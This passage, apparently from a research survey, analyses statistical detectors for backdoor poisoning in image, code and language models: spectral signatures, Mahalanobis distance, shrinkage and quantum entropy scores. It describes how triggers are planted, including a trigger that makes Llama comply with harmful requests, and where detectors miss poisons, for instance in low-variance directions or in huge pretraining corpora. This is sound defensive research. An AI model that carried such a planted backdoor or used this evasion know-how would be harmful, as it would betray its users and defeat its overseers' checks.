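An industrial data set shows that discarding a direction can hide outliers. Archimbaud and colleagues examined 520 units from a production line, with 55 measurements each, and treated two units as true outliers. One measurement had the same value for 497 units, so they could not compute the robust covariance they wanted. Dropping that measurement would have let them compute it, but both outliers stood out only through the measurement's unusual combination with another.

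Their own method, which pairs the ordinary covariance with fourth moments, used all 55 measurements to find the directions and then selected two of them. It identified both outliers with one false alarm, while the full ordinary distance raised 52 false alarms. Comparing two covariances before selecting directions avoids selecting by raw variance, but it requires enough data to compare them in every dimension. *ICS for Complex Data with Application to Outlier Detection for Density Data* (Mondon, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) notes that invariant coordinate selection fails when there are more dimensions than examples. The CIFAR-10 classes, with about 5,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, are only just within that limit.

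### Weighting the directions that remain

After choosing k, Hayase and colleagues use a quantum entropy score as a compromise between the full distance and a single direction. At their setting of β = 4, the direction of greatest whitened variance gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with variance 1, and directions in between get intermediate weights.

The compromise gives much more weight to the top direction than to the others. Suppose that k = 60 and every direction but the top one has variance 1. Poisons 10 standard deviations away along the top direction would score about 70 standard deviations above the clean average. Poisons equally far away in one of the other directions would score only 1.3 standard deviations above it. With the full distance, they would score 9 above.

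The full distance and the top direction fail on different attacks. The full distance did worse on the 62 poisons with three trigger pixels, which varied widely in only one direction after whitening. In most other directions, the clean data varied more than the poisons did, partly because errors in the covariance estimate had magnified the clean variance. Summing over all directions therefore weakened the signal from the useful one.

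The top direction did worse on the 500 one-pixel poisons. These varied widely in many directions, so a poison could lie close to the clean mean along the top direction and still have a large total distance.

The exact value of β matters less than avoiding the extremes. For the attack with 250 poisons and two pixels, the score missed 30 poisons (12%) at the best setting, β = 4. It missed 40 at β = 2, 49 at β = 8, and even more at both extremes.

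### Shrinking the covariance estimate

A defender can also keep every direction and make the estimate less extreme. Shrinkage replaces each eigenvalue λ of the sample covariance with

(1 − b)λ + bλ̄,

where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue and b is a number between 0 and 1. At b = 0 the resulting distance is the Mahalanobis distance, and at b = 1 it is the Euclidean distance in different units. For the 5,000 examples with true variance 1 in 4,096 directions, b = 0.5 raises the smallest estimated variance from 0.009 to about 0.5, so whitening can no longer magnify it a hundredfold.

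Shrinkage also raises variances that really are small. In the running example, b = 0.5 changes the clean variances of 100 and 1 to 75.25 and 25.75. If the defender whitened with this matrix, the shift of (0, 10) would have length 2.0 instead of 10. The contaminated data would have variance 1.33 along the first axis and 0.22 along the second, so the top singular vector would again point along the first axis instead of the shift. It points along the shift only if b is below about 0.09.

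*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses shrinkage in a detector for a different setting. The defender does not have the training set, only a finished model and 1,000 inputs known to be clean, and has to decide whether each new input contains a trigger. The clean inputs come from every class, so their covariance also includes differences between classes. No poisons contaminate the covariance, so the only problem in estimating it is too little data.

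For normal data and a known trigger that shifts inputs by γ, Xian and colleagues show that the best score for an input z depends on the difference between two squared distances:

zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ) = 2γᵀΣ⁻¹z − γᵀΣ⁻¹γ.

The right side is a projection of z onto Σ⁻¹γ, which is Fisher's direction again. In practice the defender does not know γ and cannot infer a direction shared by many poisons from a single new input. The detector therefore uses the full Mahalanobis distance from the clean mean, computed with a shrunken covariance.

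To choose b, they split the clean inputs into two groups, estimate the covariance on the larger one, and look for a value at which both groups' scores pass a test for having the same distribution. This guards against new clean inputs looking farther away than those used in the estimate. The representation has 512 dimensions in the ResNet-18 networks they tested, so without shrinkage, if the covariance were estimated from 1,000 normal examples, new ones would have about twice the average squared distance of those used in the estimate. They chose b = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, 0.1 for a collection of 200 image classes, and 0.7 for text.

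Performance here is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.92 to 1.00 for the shrunken distance and from 0.41 to 1.00 for a defence based on Euclidean distance. The two tied only on BadNets. For WaNet, which warps the image slightly, the figures were 0.93 and 0.41. Even a measure halfway back to Euclidean can therefore keep much of the benefit of rescaling, at least when the defender has clean data.

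Xian and colleagues report that performance varies little with b. This is mostly true on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs, performance in their harder cases worsens steadily as the measure moves towards Euclidean distance.

| Attack on traffic signs | b = 0.3 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic signal, correct labels | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Trigger that works only on one class | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

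The smallest value in the table detected the most triggers on both attacks, but the test for matching distributions did not select it. The test could not select for detection directly, because it uses only clean inputs, which don't show where the triggered ones lie.

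## Poisoned text and code: the two measures in language models

In a language model, a few coordinates can account for most of the clean variance, and a few hundred poisoned examples among millions can plant a backdoor. Both facts make it harder to find the poisons with the top singular vector. But some defenders have a small sample of trusted clean text, which they can use to estimate the clean covariance.

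### A few very large coordinates

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for each token at every layer. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeats a common definition that a model has massive activations if its largest coordinate exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. They occur on a few tokens and in a few fixed coordinates. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them as pervasive.

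Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that one such token can determine the top singular vector of a text. Let the rows of a matrix be the vectors of the text's tokens. Suppose that the massive token has squared length M and the others have total squared length R. Projecting every row onto the massive token's direction gives a total squared length of M + αR, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens follow that direction. No direction can give more than the squared top singular value σ₁², so

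σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

In the middle layers of the models they measured, M was so large that the matrix had almost no variation outside this one direction.

This result does not apply directly to the spectral score, because the theorem concerns the uncentred tokens of a single text, whereas a defender has one row per example and subtracts the mean. Subtracting the mean removes any vector that is the same in every example. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the massive token's vector keeps nearly the same direction and length across inputs, so a defender who read the representation at that token would subtract most of that vector.

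Centring does not remove a massive activation if its contribution varies between examples. If the activation is 1,000 times as long as an ordinary token's vector and the defender averages all the tokens in each text, it contributes 20 ordinary lengths to the average of a 50-token text but only 5 to that of a 200-token text. The top singular vector would then mostly measure text length. If the defender instead reads one token per text, and a share p of the clean texts have a massive activation m there, this adds variance p(1−p)‖m‖² by the mixture identity. If poisoned texts are as common as these clean texts, their shift must be roughly as long as m to determine the top singular vector.

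Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured variance across examples, which is closer to what a defender sees. They recorded activations at a chosen word in each sentence for 25 models and counted the principal components needed to explain the variance. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components explained 90% or even 95% of it. The number of components needed fell more gradually in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. The sharp drop coincided with very large activation coordinates. The largest reached about 8,000 in a small Qwen2.5 model, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

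The choice of token may explain part of this difference. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-3-8B on a special start token, which comes before every text and is never one of the chosen words. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, the related model Qwen3-4B has no start token, so an ordinary first word may carry the massive activation instead.

The remaining directions still hold useful information. Halfway through the small Qwen2.5 model, a linear classifier correctly identified grammatical features such as tense and number 96% of the time. Without whitening, the top singular vector would align with the few large components and could miss a poison shift among the others.

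Robust whitening would help if the large coordinates varied smoothly across the clean data, but less if only a small group of clean examples had them, because the robust estimator can treat rare clean examples as outliers. The problem also depends on the model's design, since *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress massive activations. These papers do not test backdoor defences, so the effect on the spectral score is a prediction.

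### How many singular vectors a code model needs

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested the unwhitened score on models that summarise Python functions in a sentence. The attacker changes a function's code without affecting what it does, and replaces its summary with a fixed sentence saying that the function loads safely from disk. A fixed trigger inserts the same unused code every time, a grammatical trigger varies that code at random, and an adaptive trigger renames variables to suit each function. Without a defence, every attack worked 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training set was poisoned.

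Their version of the score uses an example's projections onto the top k singular vectors instead of one. They varied k from 1 to 50, deleted either 10% or 15% of the examples, and took the representations from either CodeBERT or CodeT5, which are both code models. With three triggers and three poisoning rates, this made 252 combinations. The table gives the average trigger success after deletion and retraining.

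| Poisoned share of the training set | k = 1, 2 or 3 | k = 10, 15, 20 or 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

At 1% poisoning, ten singular vectors were enough to stop all three attacks, while three or fewer almost always failed. The shift therefore seems to lie mostly outside the top three directions but within the top ten. If the shift lies along an eigenvector of the clean covariance, the variance along it would be below the third largest clean variance but above roughly the tenth. The poisons add only about 1% of ‖Δ‖² to the variance, so a shift along a direction with little clean variance must be long to reach the top ten. Using three or fewer vectors fails because the shift is poorly aligned with the top directions, not because the poisons are poorly separated, although Le and colleagues did not try whitening.

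They conclude that using fewer singular vectors works better at higher poisoning rates. The alignment condition gives some reason to expect this. If the shift stays the same, poisoning at 5% adds about five times as much variance as poisoning at 1%, and poisoning at 10% adds about nine times as much. But the measured advantage is small, and the confidence intervals for the two groups of k overlap widely.

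The score may have found most of the poisons at 5% and 10%, even though the attack's success rates were high. Since 1% poisoning is enough for the attack to work every time, a defender facing 10% must remove more than nine tenths of the poisons just to get below that level. In the best setting against the fixed trigger at 5%, only 0.17% of the remaining examples were poisons, so the defender had removed about 97% of them, but the trigger still worked 28% of the time.

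A test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave a similar result. Against the grammatical trigger at 1%, filtering by the score left about 4% of the poisons in place with both k = 10 and k = 50. After retraining, the trigger worked 100% of the time with k = 10 and 50% with k = 50. Because the share of poisons left was the same, the lower success rate is weak evidence that the extra singular vectors helped.

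Le and colleagues suspect that code length and complexity contribute to the clean variance that hides the poisons. With CodeBERT, the adaptive poisons that the score missed were longer on average than those it detected at all three rates. With CodeT5, the missed ones were shorter, so any effect of length depends on the model.

### A covariance estimated from trusted text

If the defender estimates Σ_c from a trusted clean sample, the poisons cannot inflate it, so masking does not occur. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025) use such a sample to check inputs to a trained model that may contain a backdoor. They poisoned 20% of the training data in their experiments. At that rate, estimating Σ_c from the poisoned data would have capped the squared Mahalanobis distance of the poisons' mean at 4.

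Hu and colleagues' "class-agnostic" measure is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the trusted representations over all classes. They compute it at each layer using the full covariance matrix of those representations, estimated with shrinkage. The detector combines the scores from the three layers that best separate the classes in the trusted data.

The second part of the detector is called a spectral signature, but it differs from the score of Tran and colleagues. It computes the change in a single input's representation from each layer to the next, then divides the largest singular value of these changes by the sum of all the singular values. The calculation doesn't compare one example with another, so it doesn't directly use the mean shift or the clean covariance. *DUP* therefore does not compare the two measures of distance.

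The final score gives the Mahalanobis part a weight of 0.9 and the spectral part 0.1. Hu and colleagues tested the score on film reviews, with and without the spectral part, for four attacks on three models. Performance is again the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. Adding the spectral part improved 10 of the 12 results. For one attack on BART, a model with an encoder and a decoder, performance rose from 0.86 to 0.99, but the average gain in the other 11 was 0.001. They did not report results for the spectral part alone in this comparison. The version of the paper they published at the AAAI conference in 2026 uses the same formulas.

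An earlier detector, DAN, used Mahalanobis distance on text (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Expose Backdoors on the Way*). It measures the distance to the nearest class mean at every layer, standardises the distances and takes the largest. In the paper's main tests on BERT, DAN missed between 0.5% and 9.5% of triggered inputs on average, depending on the data set, while flagging 5–6% of clean ones. The best layer varied with the attack. For one attack, the distance separated triggered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly at the sixth of 12 layers but hardly better than chance at the last.

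DAN did much worse when Hu and colleagues tested it on four models. The table gives averages over those models and four attacks.

| Data set | Examples in the development set | DAN | Detector in *DUP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | about 800 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Business reviews (YELP) | 3,000 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| News articles (AG's News) | 12,000 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Layer selection explains less than half of the advantage over DAN that Hu and colleagues attribute to it, their results suggest. For the three models in their layer comparison, DAN averaged 0.76 on film reviews, while their detector averaged 0.89 with every layer and 0.97 with three selected layers. Shrinkage may account for much of the rest. BERT's representations have 768 coordinates and the Llama model's have 3,072, so a covariance estimated from about 800 examples is nearly singular or has no inverse, and DAN does not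 shrink its estimate. If the clean samples came from the development sets, the lack of shrinkage would also explain why DAN improves as those sets get larger, although the data sets differ in other ways.

### When the trusted text differs from the rest

A trusted sample is useful only if it resembles the clean data that the defender wants to check. Let the trusted data have covariance Σ_t, and let the other clean data have covariance Σ_c and a mean that differs by δ. The average squared distance of those clean examples from the trusted mean is then

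Tr(Σ_t⁻¹Σ_c) + δᵀΣ_t⁻¹δ.

If the two covariances match, the first term is the number of dimensions. The second term is the squared Mahalanobis length of the mismatch. A defender who uses only distance cannot tell this mismatch from a shift caused by poison. In the running example, with clean variances of 100 and 1, a mismatch of (0, 3) would raise the average squared distance from 2 to 11.

A small mismatch can also distort a score based on a shared direction. If the defender whitens with Σ_t and measures variance from the trusted mean, the mismatch adds (1−ε)‖δ‖² and the poisons add ε times their squared distance, both measured after whitening. At ε = 1%, a mismatch one tenth as long as the poisons' shift adds about as much as the poisons do, because the mismatch affects nearly all the data.

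In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested both kinds of score on data that differed from the trusted sample in this way. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The trusted sample contained easy questions with names from the first group. The test data contained harder questions with new names from both groups. The detector had to find the prompts that triggered the faulty rule.

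| Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Quantum entropy, after whitening with the trusted covariance | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The quantum entropy score did better than the Mahalanobis detector on both models, as we would expect if the anomalous prompts shared a direction. However, it could use the whole unlabelled test set to find that direction, while the latter had only the trusted sample. Anomalies were also common in the test data, so these results are weak evidence of how well either method detects rare poisons.

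Detectors that used only trusted data did not need whitening. A local outlier score, which normally uses Euclidean distances to the nearest trusted examples, reached 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama, slightly above the Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance to a single mean is therefore not always the better choice, although comparing an input with its nearest neighbours may itself compensate for differences in clean variance.

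Johnston and colleagues also compared detector performance with the ratio ‖Δ‖²/Tr(Σ), where Δ is the difference between the two groups' means and Σ is their combined covariance. No Mahalanobis detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Even at 0.1, the shift adds at most 2.5% of the total variance, because ε(1−ε) is at most 1/4 for any poisoned fraction ε. An unwhitened top singular vector would therefore miss the shift if it lay in a low-variance direction and another direction had more than 2.5% of the total variance.

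The main exception was a set of science questions. More than 99% of the correct answers in the trusted sample were "true", and more than 99% in the test data were "false". Detectors on Mistral averaged 0.52 on these questions, close to chance. A set of questions about city populations had a similar imbalance, but the Mistral detectors averaged 0.91 on it. A mismatch between trusted and test data harms detection most when it lies in directions that also distinguish the anomalies, and a defender cannot easily check this in advance.

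### A fixed number of poisons in a growing data set

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the data, determines whether an attack works. Attacks with 250 poisoned documents succeeded in both the smallest models and the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, while attacks with 100 did not. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on the success of a given number of poisoned examples.

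If the number of poisons stays fixed, ε falls as the data set grows. The next table shows how this changes the requirements for finding 250 poisons. The second column gives the length that the lemma of Tran and colleagues requires, as a multiple of the largest standard deviation σ. The last two columns assume normal data, equal covariances and a known Σ_c. One gives the ρ needed for a gap large enough to reduce the poison fraction to ε³, and the other the ρ at which the top singular vector begins to turn towards the shift when the defender keeps 60 directions.

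| ε (number of examples) | ‖Δ‖/σ in the unwhitened lemma | log(1/ε) | ρ for the gap | ρ for the direction, k = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (25,000) | 24 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% (250,000) | 77 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.01% (2.5 million) | 245 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 7.0 |

From the first row to the last, the lemma's bound on ‖Δ‖² rises from 600σ² to 60,000σ², while log(1/ε) only doubles. The Mahalanobis separation needed for the gap rises by about half. The requirement for finding the direction grows faster, but with 60 directions it is still the easier of the two to meet at 0.01%. With 4,096 directions, finding the direction would require a ρ of about 20.

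The theorem for robust whitening does not guarantee this advantage, because it requires on the order of d²/ε³ examples. If P poisons make up a fraction ε of the data, there are P/ε examples, so P must be at least of order d²/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, 250 poisons satisfy this only if ε is above about 6%, even in one dimension. Adding clean data lowers ε and so raises the number of poisons needed to meet the theorem's conditions, although it makes an ordinary covariance estimate more accurate.

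Masking also becomes less of a problem when poisons are this rare. At ρ = 10 and ε = 0.01%, including the poisons in the covariance reduces their squared distance only from 100 to 99. A defender could therefore whiten with the ordinary covariance and score each example by its full distance, but still could not score by the top direction. For 250 poisons among 2.5 million normally distributed examples, deleting the 375 most distant examples would remove nearly all the poisons in 60 dimensions but only one or two in 4,096.

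Poisoning is even harder to detect in pretraining data. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, ε is 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, and the unwhitened lemma requires a shift of about 1,900σ. Even with a known Σ_c and only 60 directions, the top singular vector would not begin to turn towards the shift until ρ reached about 20. In this case, finding the direction requires a larger ρ than the gap does, since the gap requires only about 12.

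Pretraining text also has no target label to narrow the search. Grouping documents by source or topic could raise ε, as sorting by label does for CIFAR-10, but only if the poisons fell into the same group. A corpus of this size is also bound to contain many unusual clean groups of more than 250 documents, such as tables, code or text in rare languages. These can lie far from the rest by either measure, so a large ρ would not be enough to identify a group as poisoned.
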